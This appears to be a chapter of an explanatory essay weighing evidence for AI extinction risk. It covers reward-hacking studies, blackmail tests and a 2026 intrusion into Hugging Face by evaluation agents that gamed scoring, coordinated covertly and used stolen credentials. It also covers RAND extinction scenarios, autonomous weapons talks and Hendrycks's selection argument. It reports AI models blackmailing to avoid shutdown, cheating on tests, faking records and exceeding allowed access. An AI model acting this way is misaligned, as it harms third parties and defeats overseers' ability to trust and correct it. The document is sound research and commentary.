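The behaviour of existing AI systems is more direct evidence than any forecast. Most of this evidence concerns the premise that systems will have goals nobody intended, and in particular reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known older case in which a program playing a boat-racing game collected the same targets over and over and never finished the course. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the behaviour to Goodhart's law, the observation that a stand-in measure stops working once something optimises hard for it. This is what Carlsmith meant by problems with proxies.

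A boat going in circles is harmless, but reward hacking would matter more if a model that learned to cheat at one task went on to misbehave at others, or if a very capable model cheated by dangerous means. Researchers have tested the first possibility in the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI found out by accident how far a capable model will go to cheat.

### Whether cheating spreads

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its models, after learning to cheat on programming tasks, also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not check this because they had neither the models nor the training environments. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, therefore tried to reproduce the result with models that anyone can download (Golechha, Black and Bloom, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

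The researchers gave four models programming problems in an environment with three known ways to pass the automatic checks without solving the problem. In one version, the prompt described these shortcuts and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt did not mention the shortcuts, but the researchers had first trained the models on about 70,000 invented news articles, papers and blog posts that mentioned them. Training then rewarded any answer that passed the checks. Afterwards, the researchers ran six tests of general misbehaviour, including tests of whether the model would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. For comparison, they put models through the same training with the shortcuts blocked.

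All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the shortcuts, even though it also forbade them. In the second version, which used the invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. Golechha and colleagues conclude that training produced cheating consistently but broader misalignment inconsistently. In the worst run of the second version, the smaller Olmo model misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across the six tests. It framed the colleague 65% of the time, and without that test the average falls to about 2.4%. When the researchers repeated the run with a different random seed, the framing rate was 39%. When they accidentally combined the two versions, the largest model misbehaved less after training than before.

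The experiment supports a modest form of the premise, that training can instil behaviour developers have explicitly forbidden. It is much weaker evidence that training instils a hidden goal, which would presumably show up in more than one of the six tests. The experiment also bears on whether people can correct such systems. In some runs, the model reasoned honestly towards a solution in writing, then cheated without having mentioned it. Developers often read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but in those runs they would have found no sign of the cheating.

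### The blackmail tests

In the best-known tests of 2025, Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an employee was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's newest large model, threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This looks like the self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and newspapers reported it that way.

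The researchers worked hard to get this result. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, described the method in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* If a model chose to email the chief executive, the team added a line to the prompt saying the chief executive was on a plane. They closed off such options one by one until the harmful action was the best one left. Lynch said they had not told the model to take that action, since it could always accept being replaced.

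*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts seemed to succeed until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that elaborate scenarios prompt AI models in a similar way. A model that is told to pursue a goal at all costs, and then to shut down, has received contradictory instructions. It might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better, which nobody would consider a threat to humanity. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to run such harmless versions as controls.

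The objection is a good one against any claim about how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. It is weaker against the narrower claim Lynch defends, that a model can choose blackmail without being told to, because a single case is enough to show that.

Later models behave very differently in these tests. *From 8B to Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports results from the blackmail scenario and two others for a range of models from nine developers. In one of the added scenarios the model can leak confidential documents, and in the other it can cancel an emergency call and let a trapped executive die. The table shows how often five of the models took the harmful action when given no added instructions about safety or monitoring.

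| Model | Blackmail | Leaking documents | Cancelling the emergency call |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

According to the post, Anthropic had measured a blackmail rate of 96% for Claude Opus 4, while its successors Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored 0%. OpenAI's models went from 91% for GPT-4.1 to 0% for GPT-5.5. The post attributes these drops to both companies having largely fixed the problem, while a commenter suggested that the newer models recognise the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did identify the scenario as a test in its answers. A score of zero is therefore weaker reassurance than it looks, though this doesn't show that the model would behave badly elsewhere.

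The re-run also counts against reading the blackmail as a fixed drive to survive. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 91% to 9% when a sentence in the prompt told it not to jeopardise human safety, and one sentence should not override a strong goal of the model's own. The instruction had much less effect on some other models, and DeepSeek Chat blackmailed at about the same rate with or without it.

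### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 are harder to dismiss as contrived, because nobody designed them to produce a frightening result. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

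Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an unapproved place to leave messages for one another, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

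Their main aim was apparently to find out how the test was scored. METR used AI tools to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack. An agent could have several reasons:

- 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it;
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts;
- 66 wanted broader access or credentials;
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

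In about 60% of cases, the primary motive was to learn about the scoring, though METR had no time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but under both explanations the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most agents had already obtained the right string illegitimately, but they had read online that the scoring program would also check how they got it, so they looked for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the string they had and received full marks. The intrusion did not improve their scores.

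This strongly supports the premise about unintended goals. The instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw, but hundreds of agents tried instead to make it look as if they had used it. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. The company thinks this may have contributed to the attack. A sceptic can fairly reply that the agents were taking a hacking test, many of them with impossible tasks, and METR agrees that the impossible tasks drove them to look for ways to cheat. But the agents' reasoning often acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits, so they were not simply confused about what they were allowed to do. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

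The evidence on power-seeking is mixed. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials, access and tools that might be useful to the group later, as Omohundro's argument predicts. But the argument also predicts that agents will protect their own operation, and many did the opposite. They volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own run or ruin their chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. Some of these volunteers believed they had no chance left anyway, so they had little to lose. OpenAI suspects that the habit of cooperating carried over from training that taught agents to work in teams.

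Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got into other companies' systems besides Hugging Face's. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed unauthorised access to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, during its own tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier praising the lessons the institute drew from it. He thinks such testing is hard because AI has trouble understanding context, which is a less sinister explanation than a hidden goal. The disclosure makes it harder to attribute these incidents to one company's model or test environment.

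### How people found out

People corrected the problem, but late. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the affected service rebuilt, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face three days later. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and OpenAI did not connect the two until the next day. It later paused part of its training.

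OpenAI already had software that might have prevented this by checking models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run it on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. In an evaluation created after the incident, OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. These findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that outside controls can work even when a system's goals are wrong. But a leading company had such controls available and failed to use them on one of its most dangerous experiments.

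Deception would make AI systems much harder to correct, and the findings on it are only partly reassuring. About 7% of the records METR examined contained entries that agents had faked. All of these were small trials meant to fool the automatic scoring. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. However, a handful of agents considered alerting a human, and none did. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the records, and cannot rule out that the model misled it.

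OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. According to METR, OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for the explanation that matters most to the premise about unintended goals.

### The distance to extinction

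Extinction or permanent disempowerment would require much more than any of these systems has shown. No system has displayed a lasting goal of its own. The agents at OpenAI got their goal from a test, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they had any other. But their project outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and more time left, and a later group rediscovered the board and adopted some of its methods.

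No AI system has kept itself running for long without people. The agents at OpenAI depended on computers that OpenAI ran and paid for. When many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, the attack dwindled. The agents also interfered with one another. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. To take power from humanity, a system would have to keep running after people tried to switch it off, and it would need computing power that they could not cut off.

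There is also no sign that the agents aimed to harm anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Some agents refused to join the attack. One held back, on ethical grounds, from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using stolen credentials. The lack of malice is good evidence against the idea, familiar from films, of a hostile machine, but it is little evidence against the idea that an AI could do harm by pursuing the wrong goal.

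Specialists differ on how alarmed to be. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. Hubinger, writing after the attack, still rated the risk from existing models as low. The two views are compatible, because a warning shot suggests what later, more capable models might do. It is unknown whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, since that question was also outside METR's remit.

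## Killer robots in fiction and in war, and what the argument says instead

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were nothing like the robots in films. "Killer robot" can mean one of those robots or one of the real weapons that arms-control diplomats discuss. The argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on neither. But films have shaped how people understand the argument, and real weapons could make some of the events it describes more likely.

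### The film machine, feature by feature

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a play first performed in 1921 in which humanity dies out. It is set in a factory that makes artificial workers from a substance resembling living flesh. Customers buy them as cheap labour, governments buy them as soldiers, and people stop having children. After a scientist alters some of the robots to make them more like humans, the robots rise up and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. They then find that nobody left alive knows how to make more robots.

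*The Terminator* depicts a machine uprising with a metal skeleton and a nuclear war, but leaves out the gradual process by which people make themselves unnecessary. In the popular image, a machine with a body suddenly becomes self-aware, hates humans and fights an open war that humans can win. The argument that AI could cause human extinction requires a competent system with the wrong goal, but none of these features.

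An AI system doesn't need a body to act. It can send money, write to a supplier, hire a contractor or operate a machine that someone else built. The agents that got into Hugging Face used stolen credentials. An AI that had lost its human helpers would still need bodies of some kind, because it would have to repair power stations and chip factories itself. A very capable AI might have the knowledge it needed but no hands, the opposite of the problem Čapek's robots faced.

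An AI also would not need to hate people to be dangerous to them. The physicist Stephen Hawking told Reddit users in 2015 that the real risk was competence, not malice. Someone building a hydroelectric dam has nothing against ants, but will flood an anthill in the valley. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating a machine's lack of hostility as evidence that it is safe.

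The awakening is more confusing, because "self-aware" has two meanings. It can mean that a system is conscious, and the argument does not depend on this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in 2014 that the main concern was not "spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make good decisions. "Self-aware" can also mean that a system can tell when developers are testing it, and some versions of the argument do need this. The awakening in the story also happens on a particular date, but real capabilities have grown through many versions of many models, so there may be no single moment when staff could notice that something had changed.

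Skynet attacks almost as soon as it can. A system that planned ahead would start an open war only if war served its goal better than any alternative. It might do better to wait, and if people kept giving it more authority, it might never need to fight.

In *The Terminator*, humans win the war, and Skynet sends its assassin back in time because it has already lost. The argument gives no reason to expect such an even contest. People can switch off AI systems while they are weak, and a system strong enough to take on all of humanity would be unlikely to leave the kind of opening that film heroes find. This last claim is open to challenge, because humans are numerous and live almost everywhere, and killing all of them is much harder than defeating their armies.

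Journalists apply the film image of killer robots even to arguments that have little in common with it. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a paper arguing that natural selection among AI systems would favour selfish ones. Genetic Literacy Project's *In Darwinian twist, AI could go ‘Terminator’*, an excerpt from a news report on the paper, describes no robots. It describes companies that first let AI draft their emails and eventually let it make high-level strategic decisions with very little oversight. Hendrycks compared AI systems to an invasive species, which can displace native ones just by outbreeding them and eating their food.

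### The case for keeping the image

Some people who take the risk seriously want to keep the comparison, as in the 2022 EA Forum essay *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*. People told that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* may assume it is something milder, such as biased software or lost jobs. But the claim is that machines could kill everyone, and a film about machines trying to do that at least conveys the stakes.

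The films are also closer to the argument than they may first appear. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off, for much the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot would. Policy researchers use the image too. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on exercises about the aftermath of human-level AI that they ran at RAND, an American research organisation, using a scenario called "Robot Insurgency".

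The defence is right about the stakes, but the image is a poor guide to prevention. Someone picturing Skynet might ban armed robots, watch for signs of consciousness and make sure that the machines seem friendly. None of these precautions would stop a company from giving an unarmed, polite system control of something important before anyone knew what its goals were.

### How everyone could die without a robot army

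Three routes to extinction come up most often. An AI could deliberately attack people with dangerous technologies that already exist. It could use up or ruin what people need to live, as a side effect of some other project. Or the systems that supply food, power and medicine could collapse because they had come to depend on AI.

A catastrophe can cause extinction directly, by killing everyone, or indirectly, by leaving survivors without the means to carry on. Direct extinction is hard to bring about because few things can reach every human. Experts think nuclear war is fairly unlikely to end the species, partly because extinction would probably have to come through after-effects such as ruined land and scarce resources. Vold and Harris apply the distinction to AI and consider direct extinction even less likely than indirect extinction.

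In May 2025, RAND published the most concrete study of deliberate attack by AI, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project and carried it out with an engineer and a mathematician. He describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team were sceptics who hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a disaster that left survivors able to rebuild the population.

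They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change:

- **Nuclear war** would probably fall short. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them, too few to target everyone or to irradiate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places that would burn most, they would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Disease** could do it in principle. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team nevertheless concluded that an engineered attack could come close to killing everyone. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves when they saw what was happening.
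- **Climate change** of the ordinary kind would not do it, because people would move, if necessary to the poles. But industry can produce gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. An AI would have to arrange their production on a large scale without international monitors noticing.

Two of the three scenarios therefore counted against the team's hypothesis. Vermeer still stresses how hard they would be to carry out. An AI would need an objective to cause extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough. It would also have to keep running without people, because causing extinction would take further work after society began to collapse. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, and that none of the scenarios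 could happen by accident. The Sociable, a technology news site, summarised the report as finding that AI was unlikely at present to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to and gave it enough access and authority.

Vermeer does not think the result justifies stopping AI development, because that would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. The first three would help whether or not AI ever became dangerous.

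The study is good evidence against the assumption that a sufficiently clever machine could easily kill everyone. Its main weakness is the requirement that the system have killing everyone as an objective. If "objective" means a final goal, almost no one who worries about unaligned AI expects a system to have this one. In the wrong-goal picture, a system could adopt killing people as a means to something else, such as preventing interference, without anyone having intended it. Vermeer allows for something close to this when he writes that someone could unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities.

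The study also covers only hazards that people already understand. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a superintelligence would find a method that nobody at RAND had thought of. This may be true, but it is almost impossible to check, whereas other researchers can check RAND's reasoning step by step. A more serious limitation is the study's definition of extinction, which excludes an attack that killed 99.99% of people and left the rest under the attacker's control. Such an attack would very probably still be an existential catastrophe.

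AI systems could cause human extinction as a side effect, without attacking anyone. People have exterminated many species without wishing them harm, mostly by taking over their habitats. An economy run by AI systems with no interest in human survival might cover farmland with power plants and computing centres, or change the atmosphere in ways that machines could tolerate and people could not. The systems might foresee this result and carry on, so it would not be an accident in Vermeer's sense. But an economy can grow like this only if it no longer needs human workers or customers and humans can no longer stop it. Disempowerment would therefore have to come first, and extinction would then depend on whether the systems thought it worthwhile to leave us some room.

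The third route is through ordinary dependence on AI. Suppose that thousands of hospitals, ports and banks rely on the same AI model. A single flaw could make them all fail on the same day, which engineers call a common-mode failure. One failure could also cause another. For example, a fault in the power grid could stop the water pumps, and hospitals might then have to close. Sienicki and Sienicki treat these chains of failures as a separate mechanism, because spare capacity can stop them but is little use if every spare has the same flaw.

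Neither pattern would come close to killing everyone on its own, because people live in very different conditions and some depend much less than others on electricity or global trade. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, notes that some cataclysms of the distant past might wipe out humans if they happened now. But the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites earlier research that put an extremely low probability on a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Collapse could more plausibly contribute to extinction, for example by leaving governments unable to respond to a pandemic they might otherwise have contained.

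### What an argument for extinction has to show

Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki published their analysis in October 2026. They call it a failure-mode analysis, loosely borrowing the term for a method engineers use to work out how a machine could break. They assign no scores and do not estimate the probability of extinction. They trace possible paths from an initial failure to a final outcome and ask which barriers would have to fail at each step.

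For AI to cause an existential catastrophe through a disaster, an initial failure must have serious effects in the real world. Those effects must then spread widely and overcome attempts to stop them until they threaten civilisation as a whole. Finally, efforts to survive or rebuild must fail. Each step needs its own evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face provides evidence about the early steps but hardly any about the later ones.

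The endpoint can be extinction, a collapse that humanity can never reverse, or permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of reaching any of them into two parts:

*P*(existential outcome) = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*

Here *p* is the probability that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints if that happens, and *r* is the probability of reaching an endpoint without such a catastrophe, for instance because people gradually hand over control and cannot get it back. With made-up values of 10% for *p*, 95% for *Q* and 1% for *r*, the total is 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%. Most of the risk in this example comes from the path without a catastrophe, which a study of nuclear war and pandemics would never examine.

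They also warn against estimating a separate chance of avoiding each endpoint and multiplying the results. Suppose the chance of avoiding each of the three endpoints after a catastrophe is 90%. If the endpoints were independent, the chance of avoiding all three would be about 73%. But the same ruined institutions might cause all three, in which case it could be as high as 90%. If no two of them ever occurred together, it would be 70%.

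Another of their quantities is the capability-control gap, the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can do to supervise and stop them. They acknowledge that neither side of the gap has an agreed unit. Even if they had one, a widening gap might still leave enough of a safety margin, and a gap that stayed the same might already be too wide. The paper contains no new data and no forecast. It concludes that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why survivors of the initial disaster would not recover.

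RAND's team reached a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. They assumed an AI was trying to kill everyone and found that the hardest part was reaching the last isolated communities. Both analyses suggest that permanent disempowerment is easier to bring about than extinction, since it doesn't require killing every survivor.

### The killer robots that exist

In war, a killer robot is an autonomous weapon, and it need not look like a robot. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, so its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone is not autonomous if its pilot watches a screen and decides when to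 fire. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles.

Activists say armed forces have already used drones that choose their own targets in a few conflicts, though not yet widely, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report in Mint. The laws of war apply to these weapons as to any other. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The Red Cross doubts that armies can reliably meet these duties with weapons whose effects are hard to predict and limit. The UN human rights office worries about who would be accountable for an unlawful killing, and about armed groups and criminals obtaining the weapons.

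Diplomats have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Support for negotiating new rules grew during 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states willing to start negotiations on a draft text rose from over 40 to over 70 during a week of talks in March. The treaty's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. The group had settled on elements of a possible agreement but not on whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations, according to a Red Cross statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

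The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference that many hoped would begin those negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed it. *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Any one of the 128 member states can block a decision. Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of some meetings, but the conference ended in a compromise before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The expert group has two more years to "elaborate" an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

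Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue for a 14th year. Some observers and former military officials now say states should consider negotiating outside the treaty, where no single country could veto the result. But the states most likely to build these weapons might then refuse to sign.

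Little of this dispute concerns extinction. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, and even then humanity could recover. A swarm of drones can massacre a town's inhabitants, but it runs out of fuel and ammunition, and people have to build and supply the next one. A force that could hunt down everyone on Earth would need factories, mines and power stations that ran without human workers. Grey and Segerie class these weapons as a form of misuse, separate from misalignment.

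They could still raise the risk. Automation can leave commanders less time to check whether an apparent attack is real. Sienicki and Sienicki cite research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on how AI could make nuclear powers more likely to misread one another. If RAND's team is right that even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors, these dangers add more to the risk of catastrophe than to the risk of extinction.

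A misaligned AI would also have an easier time if software already controlled the weapons. RAND's hypothetical AI had to take over physical systems and persuade people to help it. It would have less of this to do if an army already routinely acted on orders from software. Weapons controlled by software would also be useful to a human dictator, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and sometimes have. If a small group could hold power indefinitely without anyone's obedience, the result could be the permanent dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

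### What the imagery does to public opinion

Campaigners chose the name "killer robots" knowing what it would bring to mind, and critics have accused them of exploiting films to frighten people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether films have such an effect in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). In a survey experiment, they asked Americans which popular science-fiction films they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. People who had seen more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to the weapons. The connection was stronger among those whom the researchers had first prompted to think about popular culture.

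The researchers controlled the prompt but not how much science fiction people had watched over the years, so the basic link may reflect some other difference between people who watch a lot of it and people who don't. The result suggests that films give people associations that matter more when something brings them to mind. It does not show that opposition to autonomous weapons comes from films, and the Red Cross's legal objections do not depend on science fiction.

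Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a nationally representative sample of just over 1,000 people in Britain for *Scary Robots* (2019). When asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots. The researchers then presented eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, both hopeful, caused more excitement than concern. In one, AI makes life easier, and in the other it makes life longer. The best-known stories were about automation, followed by AI becoming more powerful than humans. Respondents felt that they had no influence over how AI developed, and many blamed the power of companies or governments. The survey predates ChatGPT, and people who now use AI every day may be less likely to confuse it with robots.

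A different complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. People were considerably more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they saw.

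This is strong evidence against the idea that more public concern about one danger must mean less about another, but weaker evidence about politics. The participants saw a few headlines and answered questions shortly afterwards, whereas critics of extinction talk are often concerned about what lawmakers, journalists and funders choose to work on. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence cannot spend that month on discrimination in hiring, and an experiment with headlines can't measure how often such trade-offs happen.

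## How competition could select for AI systems that serve themselves

Competition might produce dangerous AI systems even if no developer wanted them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. It would not help much if some developers built systems that cared about people, because others would build less caring ones that spread faster.

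### Why selection would act on AI systems

Hendrycks applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. AI systems already vary, and he expects this to continue because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New systems retain traits from earlier ones because developers modify old versions, reuse training data and imitate successful rivals. Systems also spread at different rates because customers adopt some far more than others.

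He adds that retention requires only some resemblance between one version and the next, and supports this with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 and which contains nothing about genes. If *z* is a trait and *w* is the number of successors a system leaves, then

change in average *z* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)] / average *w*

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term covers the change in the trait, Δ*z*, between a system and its successors, averaged over the population. Suppose half of all AI systems deceive their users, and each deceiver leaves 1.2 successors for every one that an honest system leaves. If successors are exactly like their predecessors, the share of deceivers rises from 50% to 54.5% in one round. But if developers make a tenth of the deceivers' successors honest, the share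 falls to 49.1%.

So a little correction can cancel a large advantage, provided that developers can tell which systems are deceptive. For Hendrycks's argument to work, Lewontin's conditions must hold and selection must also be stronger than people's efforts to correct its results. He gives two reasons to expect that it will be.

One is speed, because how far evolution goes depends on the number of generations. He thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. This would require AI systems to design their successors without waiting for people. Leading developers now release new models weeks or months apart, and people approve each release.

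His other reason is that competition has already eroded safety. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Modern language models perform much better at far more tasks, but nobody can work out their reasoning from their internal numbers, and they sometimes acquire abilities that surprise their developers. This is a real loss of control, but in the blackmail tests described earlier, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI behaved much better than their predecessors. That suggests companies also compete to make models that behave well, or at least models that do well on tests of behaviour.

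### What "selfish" means

The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of grazing animals, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. The fluke presumably has no idea what it is doing, but Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish because it helps the fluke spread at the expense of others. He uses the word the same way for AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits more narrowly, as those that expand AI systems' influence at humans' expense. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build successors that are more intelligent and harder for people to understand.

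Competition can select for AI systems that are hard to remove, even if those systems don't want anything. Suppose an office uses two scheduling programs. It can delete one in a minute, but removing the other would take a week because it is so entangled with the payroll. When the office cuts costs, it deletes the easy one. After thousands of offices have made the same choice, most of the surviving programs will be hard to remove. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), an essay for TIME, Hendrycks writes that "we will select against AIs that are easy to turn off". Selection can have this effect without any foresight, whereas Omohundro's chess robot becomes hard to switch off only because it can foresee that being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal.

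However, "selfish" has a broad meaning here. According to the TIME essay, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has behaved selfishly, even without any intent. A combine harvester that replaces farm workers would also be selfish by that definition. If the word applies to any technology that spreads while someone loses out, then selfish AI systems will certainly spread, but we can infer little from this about how dangerous they will be.

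### How firms come to hand over their decisions

Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a story he calls speculative. Companies give AI agents goals such as planning a marketing campaign, along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes the limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent behaves like the others most of the time but, unlike them, can commit a crime on the rare occasions when doing so is profitable and hard to detect. The company does slightly better than its competitors, and some of them copy it.

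Human oversight disappears in a similar way. At first, managers check everything the agent does. After a year without errors, the checks look like a waste of money, and a company that drops them can move faster. Companies then set vaguer goals and let agents use bank accounts, direct other AI systems, and hire and fire staff. In the version for TIME, a chief executive sees more cautious businesses falling behind and ends up as chief executive mostly in name. Once AI systems also run the development of new AI systems, people have lost much of their influence over what later systems are like.

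Each company in the story acts sensibly given what its rivals do, as in the game between two developers who both rush their products out. The story is least convincing about crime. A company whose agent commits fraud may face prosecution, and larger gains give investigators more reason to look. Hendrycks would reply that capable agents will be good at avoiding detection. If so, lawbreaking agents have an advantage only where the law is poorly enforced, and governments can influence enforcement.

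### Why cooperation might not extend to humans

Evolution produces cooperation as well as cheats and parasites. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and worker ants raise the queen's young without having any of their own. Hendrycks therefore asks whether the main mechanisms thought to produce cooperation would lead AI systems to treat humans well.

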